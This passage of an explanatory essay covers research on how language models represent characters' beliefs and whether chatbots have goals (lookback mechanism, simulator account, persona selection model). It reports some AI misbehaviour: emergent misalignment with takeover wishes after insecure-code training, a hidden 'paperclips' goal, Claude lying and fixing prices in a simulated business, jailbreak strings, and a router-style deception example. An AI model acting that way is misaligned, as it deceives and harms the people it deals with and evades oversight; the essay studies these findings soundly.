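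Zhu and colleagues looked for both perspectives in Mistral-7B, a post-trained model with seven billion weights. They paired each BigToM story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." They trained one set of linear probes to predict whether the statement is true according to an all-knowing observer, and another to predict whether it is true according to the main character. The two labels differ only when Noor doesn't see the swap.

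Probes could predict the all-knowing observer's answer from many attention heads. Most heads held no information about Noor's answer, but probes could predict it with over 80% accuracy from a group in the middle layers. Some heads held information about both answers. Zhu and colleagues describe the observer's view as the model's own belief, but the probes show only that the model distinguishes what is true in the story.

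A probe can read information that a model doesn't use, so the researchers also tested whether changing the activations changed the model's answers. In the attention heads with the most accurate probes, they shifted the activations in the direction that stands for "true for the character, false in fact". This raised Mistral's accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 33% to 66%, while a shift in a random direction changed nothing. The first shift also lowered its accuracy on questions about true beliefs from 95% to 85%.

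After the intervention, Mistral got both versions of a story right 58% of the time, up from 31%. A crude push towards outdated information would not explain this gain, because it would raise accuracy on false beliefs and lower it on true ones without helping the model to tell the two apart. Most likely, the model could already make this distinction, but a bias towards the facts hid it until the intervention reduced that bias. The results for a second model, DeepSeek-7B, looked more like a crude push. Its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but it got both versions right only 38% of the time, up from 37%.

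The direction that Zhu and colleagues found with belief questions also affected predictions of action, raising Mistral's accuracy from 30% to 40% on actions that follow from a false belief. This is modest evidence that the model uses a representation of the character's belief to predict the character's actions.

### The lookback mechanism

Prakash and colleagues went further and traced how a model gets from a story to an answer. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The prompt asks what Carla believes the cup contains. Their main model was the post-trained Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, and they studied 80 cases per experiment, all of which it had answered correctly. They found four steps:

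1. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all "second".
2. It copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the activations at the word "coffee", which also hold the drink's own mark, "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their marks reach the last token of the prompt. Attention matches them with the copies at "coffee" and retrieves "second drink".
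4. Attention then uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee" itself, which becomes the answer.

Prakash and colleagues call the last two steps lookbacks. In each of them, two copies of the same mark end up in different places. One copy, the address, sits beside information that may be needed later. The other, the pointer, sits at the token that needs it. In an attention head, a later token t draws on an earlier token s with a weight proportional to

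exp(q_t · k_s / √d),

where the head calculates the list of numbers q_t from the activations at t and k_s from those at s, and d is the length of the lists. A pointer and its address give a large product, so the head reads from the right place. The arrangement suits a model that processes a story before it knows what the question will be.

To test steps 3 and 4, the researchers replaced the activations at the last token of the original story with those from a second story. The second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so that the right answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned. Replacing the activations after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the activations contained the word itself. Replacing them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is the first drink in the original story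 but the wrong answer in both. The model should retrieve "beer" if the transplanted activations mean "first drink". The answer would have been "tea" if the model had simply copied it forward, and would have stayed "coffee" if the model did not use these activations.

Another experiment tested steps 1 and 2. The researchers changed the marks at the names and containers but kept the activations at the drinks fixed, and the answer switched to the other drink. When they let the activations at the drinks change too, the answer mostly stayed the same. This is expected if the address and the pointer come from the same mark, because they then change together and still match.

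If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model uses a third lookback. It gives the sentence about visibility its own mark, which later tokens use to retrieve information about the person observed. When the researchers replaced this sentence's activations with those from a story in which the character could see, the answer changed from "unknown" to the correct drink. From layer 24 to layer 31, replacing the activations at either the visibility sentence or the question alone had no effect, but replacing both did, as expected if a pointer has to match an address. Prakash and colleagues think the retrieved information is the mark of the observed character, but two characters are too few to be sure.

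Recall cannot explain these results, because the stories draw on 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents, which allow more than two billion combinations for a single story pattern. A rule that picks the drink closest to the character's name in the text might give many of the same answers, but it would not predict "beer" after the transplant.

### How far the mechanism reaches

Still, the stories are very simple, and the prompt includes the rules that characters form a belief only when they perform or observe an action, and that the answer is otherwise "unknown". In the story about Bob and Carla, nobody has a false belief, and Carla has no belief about the bottle at all. When characters know only their own actions, asking what Carla believes the cup contains amounts to asking what she put in it. The first two lookbacks could therefore be a general method for tracking who did what to which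 object. The third is more specific to beliefs, since it changes what a character knows according to what she can see.

Prakash and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on BigToM, a set of stories that includes characters with false beliefs, and describe the evidence as preliminary. Llama 3 again appeared to use pointers to the position of the answer, in nearly the same layers. When the researchers swapped the activations for whether the character had seen the change, answers that fit a false belief became ones that fit a true belief, and vice versa. The directions in the activations that carried this information differed considerably between BigToM and the earlier stories. The model seems to reuse a procedure, but it may not store beliefs in a single place for every kind of text.

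The procedure appeared in Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights and in the post-trained Qwen2.5 with 14 billion. But when a story had three characters, three containers and three drinks, and stated who could see whom, none of the three models consistently answered correctly. They could still answer when characters knew only their own actions, and Qwen used the same lookbacks in those cases. One would expect a real but limited belief tracker to make errors as the number of characters grows. These errors also mean that the experiments provide little evidence about how models would handle a novel, where dozens of characters learn things from hints, rumours and lies.

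None of the lookback experiments tested wishes alongside beliefs, but the story of Marta and the switched bus signs would. If she hasn't noticed the switch, she boards the bus marked "Coast" when she longs for the sea and the one marked "Mountains" when she is sick of it. If she saw somebody switch the signs, she makes the opposite choice in each case. Changing a model's representation so that she saw the switch should therefore change its prediction from "Coast" to "Mountains" when she longs for the sea, and from "Mountains" to "Coast" when she is sick of it. A fixed association between seeing the switch and one of the signs could not produce both changes.

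## The chatbot's character and whose goals it has

A chatbot is also a kind of character. The network behind it predicts what a helpful assistant would write next, much as it might predict what Marta would do next. The assistant's replies often seem to express wishes. Those wishes might belong only to the character, as Marta's do, or the network might have goals of its own.

### The simulator account

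One influential answer, which dates from 2022, describes a language model as a simulator. On this view, the network is like the laws of physics. The laws govern a woman who wants to see the sea, but the laws don't want anything. Similarly, the network produces characters with goals, and it makes sense to ask about goals only for the characters. The argument has three steps:

- Text is evidence of the processes that produced it, including people's thoughts and aims.
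- A predictor can keep lowering its loss only by modelling those processes.
- A good enough predictor can therefore simulate agents with any goals, without sharing those goals.

Text is often incomplete evidence about its writer. In the toy encyclopedia, two different populations of authors could write articles that no reader could tell apart.

The claim about loss applies to the limit of prediction, where a predictor has the lowest possible loss. Such a predictor must give the right probabilities for every text, which leaves little room for shortcuts. Existing networks are far from this limit. One transformer predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly without learning the law of gravity, so a low loss doesn't reveal which processes a network has modelled. In *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, Greenblatt (2023) sees little point in reasoning about the limit, because he expects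 AI to have changed the world radically before anyone gets close to it.

The conclusion about goals has better support, because of how prediction training works. Suppose two words are equally likely to come next, and one would make the rest of the text easier to predict. An agent that wanted a low loss might favour that word. But the training text already exists, so favouring the word cannot change what follows. If the model raises the word's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, its expected loss on this token rises from 0.693 to 0.714 nats, and its loss on later tokens does not fall. A commenter makes this argument in general terms under Beth Barnes's post *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*.

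Prediction training therefore doesn't reward a network for steering events, but this doesn't prove that a trained network has no goals. Barnes thinks an agent that a network simulates might become part of the network itself, possibly by accident. For example, a network might predict better by assuming that the text comes from a language model that is trying to predict accurately, and training would then strengthen that assumption. She describes this as speculative.

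### One writer or many

Greenblatt's main objection is that "simulation" suggests a single person. He gave a 2022 OpenAI model the opening of a news report in which Senator John McCain tends bar at a seedy nightclub. From a few quick samples, he estimated that the model assigned about 90% probability to the text coming from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. The model presumably could not identify the writer or the publication date. Its prediction therefore combined what many possible writers would put next, as in the sum over authors for the encyclopedia.

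The sum also covers a character's possible wishes, so the network need not contain a single answer to what Marta wants. It might give "coast" a probability of 0.7 and "mountains" 0.3. A program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, and once "coast" is in the text, the model predicts the rest as a story about a woman who wanted to go to the coast.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) take a similar view of chatbots in *Role play with large language models*. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that, on this view, a model can role-play many agents and at any moment plays a weighted combination of all those that fit the text so far. Defenders of the simulator account told Greenblatt that they had always meant a distribution that narrows as the text gets longer, so the disagreement on this point is mostly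 about wording.

His second objection, that a good predictor can be very bad at producing text, is stronger. Suppose a model gives 1% probability at every position to a token that never occurs in its training text. This adds only 0.01 nats to its loss per token. But if the model writes 1,000 tokens, the stray token will appear at least once with probability 0.99996. The training text has no examples of what follows that token, so the model could do anything after it without affecting its loss.

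Barnes doubts that calling a model a "simulator" adds much to saying that it predicts the next token as it would appear in the training data. Her plainer description is sometimes better for working out what a model will output. For example, if somebody asks for the result of an expensive experiment that nobody has run, a predictor should produce what people would have written, which might be an invented result, whereas a simulator of the world should produce the real one.

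Barnes's other example is a prompt that gives the title of a blog post but not the text, and asks what the post says. Models often describe the contents anyway. She recalls someone arguing that no training could teach a model to distinguish such an invention from a real quotation, because in both cases it simulates a person reading a web page. Barnes replies that copying and inventing are quite different computations, so some internal difference should be detectable. A commenter defends the word "simulator" because it reminds people that the training text was written by many authors, and therefore how much a model's behaviour should vary with its prompt.

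### Predicting a person and being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting what a person writes is a different and harder task than writing it. If so, a network that can simulate a person need not contain anything like a copy of that person. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. To write the line "8,633, 89, 97", a person can pick the two primes and multiply them, but a predictor is given 8,633 first and has to find the factors. With primes hundreds of digits long, a computer can still write the line easily, but predicting the factors from the product is practically impossible.

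People can be unpredictable in the same way. Anyone can make up a string of nonsense words that ends in "mongo", but a mind would need to know a great deal about the speaker to give "mongo" a 20% probability beforehand. Yudkowsky also imagines an actress who predicts somebody's mistakes and performs them on stage. Performing them doesn't make her as error-prone as the person she plays.

He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as humans do. Commenters objected that his title is about what models are, while his argument is about the task they train on. The criticism is fair, because a model can predict most text well without being able to factor large numbers. The actress is still a useful example for the question of goals, because she has to know what a person wants in order to play them convincingly,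 but doesn't have to want it herself.

### The Assistant

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the simulator account to chatbots. All three work at Anthropic, and much of their evidence comes from its chatbot, Claude. A chatbot program presents each conversation to the network as a script with parts for a user and an "Assistant", and the network continues the Assistant's part. Even a base model can do this passably if the script opens with examples of helpful replies.

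According to the persona selection model, prediction training teaches a network to simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the best way to predict a chatbot's behaviour is to ask what sort of character the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues think discussing the Assistant's goals is as sensible as discussing those of a character in a novel. They leave open whether anything else in the system has goals.

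On this account, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. If c is a possible character, x a request and y the reply that training reinforces, then

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c | x) × P(y | x, c).

Suppose a network's initial odds are 49 to 1 that the Assistant is helpful rather than malicious. Suppose also that a helpful programmer writes code with an unrequested security hole 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one training example with such a hole, the odds are about even. After two, they are 51 to 1 that the Assistant is malicious. But if the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, both characters would be about equally likely to write it, and the odds would hardly change. Marks and colleagues think training only roughly resembles this kind of updating.

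### A character or a way of talking

A sceptic could say that post-training teaches a network only to write in an assistant's style, and much of the behavioural evidence is compatible with this. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that the network draws on human characters. But people often write "our ancestors", so a network that had learned only phrases would write it too.

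In another test, the researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". They consider it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal, which is common in stories about AI takeover. The response is therefore good evidence that Claude drew on fictional machines, but Claude could have done so by recalling a familiar plot.

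Experiments that vary the training data separate the explanations better:

| Training | If the network learns only phrasing | If it learns about a character | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code in reply to ordinary requests | More insecure code, little change elsewhere | Changes in unrelated conversations | It expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world |
| The same code, but the user asks for it | The same effect as before | Little change elsewhere | No broad change for the worse |
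| Statements that an AI called Pangolin answers in German | More such statements | Replies in German when told to act as Pangolin | It replied in German |

The first two rows give the most informative comparison, because the replies are essentially the same and only the requests differ. A network that only copied the style of the replies should have changed in the same way both times. The Pangolin result is also hard to explain by copying, since the training data included no examples of Pangolin speaking German. But a network could still produce this result by linking the name to the word "German" and that word to the language, without representing anything that Pangolin wants.

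Studies of activations support the idea that post-training reuses characters from earlier training. Wang and colleagues, cited by Marks and colleagues, studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after narrow training. Researchers could increase or reduce this behaviour by changing the feature that controlled it most strongly. The same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Lu and colleagues found a direction in several models' activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. It also exists in the base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional humans. Steering a chatbot away from the Assistant along this direction seemed to make it stop identifying itself as an AI assistant.

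These interventions show that the networks use the states. But Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may find states from earlier training easier to interpret than those formed in post-training. If so, the studies would overstate how much post-training reuses earlier states. Malice and professionalism are also traits rather than goals. A trait can affect every reply, as the sentiment unit affected every product review, without leading to different means of reaching an end when circumstances change.

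There is some behavioural evidence that a chatbot can pursue one goal by different means. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to maximise profit in a simulated business, it agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. These quite different actions served the same goal, although the prompt had stated that goal.

A harder test could build on the Pangolin study. Researchers would train a network on statements that Pangolin wants to save water, with no advice on how to do it, and then ask Pangolin to plan a garden. If the network had learned only phrases, its reply might mention saving water but list the usual garden plants. If the network simulated a character with this goal, Pangolin should choose plants that survive drought, but allow plants that need more water if the garden has a large tank of rainwater that would otherwise overflow. Changing the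 state that represents the goal should then change the choice of plants both with and without the tank.

### When the character breaks down

Chatbots sometimes write things that no plausible character would. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned privately that it does, answered that it does not, and then corrected itself. Models have also claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and some meaningless strings of text make them comply with requests they usually refuse.

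Marks and colleagues compare such errors to a novel in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. Whether the novelist wanted the character to be wrong or did not know the correct boiling point, the sentence is still an attempt to portray the character. The error would count against the persona selection model only if the words served some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message.

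This explanation is reasonable for sums and spelling, where the network itself may lack the knowledge, but it could be used to excuse any failure. To be testable, it should predict which errors will disappear as networks become more capable. If a network had all the relevant knowledge but kept making an error that consistently served some purpose the Assistant doesn't have, that would be evidence of another source of goals.

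### Other places a goal could come from

Marks and colleagues describe several views of how much the Assistant explains:

| View | Source of goals besides the Assistant |
|---|---|
| Operating system | None, because the network only runs the simulation |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which character to play |
| Actor | Another human-like character, who plays the Assistant |
| Narrative | The story as a whole, which might have a helpful Assistant become corrupt |
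| Shoggoth, after a fictional monster | The network itself, whose aims could be quite unlike a person's |

On the router view, a system can mislead people even when none of its characters lies. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A company trains it to answer questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob honestly doesn't know the results, so studying his beliefs and wishes would not reveal the deception.

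Marks and colleagues give two main reasons to expect that the Assistant explains most of a chatbot's behaviour. Post-training may mostly bring out abilities that a network already has, and reusing a character is simpler than learning to pursue goals from scratch. They compare this reuse to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different animals. But they point out that networks with no previous training have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone. Those networks had no characters to reuse, so any goal-directed behaviour they showed must have come from somewhere else.

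In the most interesting test they report, the prompt is written in the voice of a user, who promises the Assistant an easy probability problem if a coin lands heads and a request for help poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The prompt ends just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and with the sides of the coin swapped, it usually favoured the outcome that led to the task Claude prefers. The base model typically gave each side about 50%.

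Neither pure prediction nor an assistant's writing style would favour one side of a fair coin, so post-training had evidently changed how the network continues text even outside the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues say that several views can explain this. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, it may have learned to tell stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would want, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text.

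A simpler possibility is that post-training made harmful text, and any words that lead up to it, less likely everywhere. Researchers could test this by offering two harmless tasks, one of which Claude likes much better. A general aversion to harmful text would then not affect the coin, but a preference for certain tasks still would.

Other behaviour outside conversations is evidence against the network having strong aims of its own. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it continued the text as though the request were part of a computer file instead of writing a poem, much as a base model might.

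### Why a perfect predictor can act badly

A simulated agent with a clear goal can still be bad at pursuing it, because predicting an action differs from choosing one. Douglas and colleagues describe two ways this happens, both of which affect even predictors that are perfect on their training data.

One problem arises when the people in the data knew something that the data doesn't show. Suppose a stock trader has private information and always makes a profit. A model trained only on her trades and profits learns, correctly, that a profit follows every trade. If it then trades in her place, it has to guess whether to buy or sell, but it still predicts a profit. It treats its guess as evidence of private information, even though the guess wasn't based on any. Douglas and colleagues suggest that something similar happens when a chatbot guesses that a paper's author is called Maxwell and then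 treats the guess as fact.

The other problem concerns the agent's own future choices. In a game with three rounds, a player picks a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds win for certain, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. After starting with a diamond, they win only a quarter of the time, because they rarely pick two more. By Bayes' theorem,

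P(diamond first | win) = (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = 1/3.

A program can simulate a winner by conditioning the model on the game ending in a win and having it predict the moves. The simulated player then starts with a heart two times out of three, although it would always follow a diamond with two more diamonds. It usually avoids a diamond, the best opening, because the players in the model's data were unlikely to follow it up properly.

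More data from the same players would not help, but training on the model's own successful games does. In this game, each round of such training doubles the odds of starting with a diamond:

| Stage | Probability of a diamond first | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| First simulated winner | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
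| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, repeating this procedure leads to the best possible play. They also tested it on small transformers playing noughts and crosses against a random opponent. When it went first, a model told to win scored 0.71 on average, counting a draw as half a win. After two rounds of retraining, it scored 0.83. They did not test full-scale language models, but reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own outputs, so it could teach a chatbot to take account of what it will do next.

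### Better at acting, worse at predicting

Training that makes a model better at acting can also make it worse at prediction. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared two families of base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which favours replies that people rate highly. On nine collections of text, the chatbots consistently predicted the next token less well than their base models, even in conversations between people and chatbots. Further training on each collection did not close the gap.

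Acting well can make a chatbot worse at predicting text. Suppose people begin a certain kind of answer in three ways, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A predictor that matches these probabilities has an average loss of 1.04 nats. A chatbot that gives the most common opening a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each has an average loss of 1.55 nats, even if its opening is always a good one.

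The chatbots did concentrate their probabilities in this way. When one continued its own text, its top choice had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for a base model. The researchers also collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common 10-gram appeared in 60 of a chatbot's 100 answers, almost twice as many as for the base model. Long phrases often recurred in the same order, with varied text in between.

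Li, Shi and colleagues suggest that these phrases work as an implicit plan. Linear probes on a chatbot's activations predicted its next few tokens better than similar probes on a base model did, which is consistent with planning. But repetitive text is easier to predict even without planning, and the researchers did not intervene on the supposed plan to test it.

They also argue that the trade-off may be permanent for a network of a given size, because an agent has to count on its own future actions, while a predictor has to preserve all the uncertainty in other people's text. The results fit this argument but can't establish it, since they cover only a few models from 2023 and 2024. A larger network might act predictably as an assistant and still predict other text well, much as Claude Opus 4.6 continued a computer file when the script was missing. The experiments do show that next-token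 accuracy is a poor measure of agency, because the same training can lower accuracy while improving agency.

### Representing a goal and having one

A network that predicts Marta's choice from an internal state for her wish represents a goal, but in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that having beliefs and desires requires both internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They think language models meet the first condition. Whether models meet the second depends on whether their outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting some goal. They find the evidence from models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

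A base model seems to fail this condition. It will write a story in which Marta goes to the coast, and then another in which somebody else avoids the sea. If the network itself wanted to get to the sea, characters in its other stories should tend to go to the coast too. Each character's goal is stable only as long as the text about that character continues.

Other philosophers' theories set different conditions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents have beliefs and desires by the philosopher Jerry Fodor's standards. These agents are programs that keep their plans and observations in ordinary language and use a language model to act on them. The paper acknowledges that one kind of functionalist might disagree, because the agents' internal workings differ so much from a human's. That difference would not matter under a theory based only on dispositions. Researchers could therefore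 agree on every fact about how a chatbot works and still disagree about whether it wants anything.

For current chatbots, reinforcement learning weakens two reasons for attributing goals only to the characters. Unlike prediction training, it can reward a network for steering events, because the model writes the text itself and its reward can depend on how the whole reply or task turns out. The model can therefore earn more reward by choosing a word for what it makes possible later. Reinforcement learning may also produce a network that pursues reward in ways that no character from its earlier training would explain.

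The other reason was that a base model's goals change with the story. Post-training makes one character appear in nearly every conversation, with much the same preferences each time. An observer would then see the same stable behaviour whether the network had goals of its own or only simulated an Assistant that had them. Marks and colleagues' impression is that their account did not become less useful during 2025, when companies greatly expanded post-training. They expect that even more post-training would give a network more opportunity to develop goals outside any character.

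Researchers could build on the coin experiment by finding the state that represents the Assistant's preference between two harmless tasks, reversing it, and having the network continue the user's text. If the coin now favoured the other task, the bias would come from the network's representation of the Assistant. If the Assistant's choices changed but the coin still favoured the original task, the bias would come from something else in the network.
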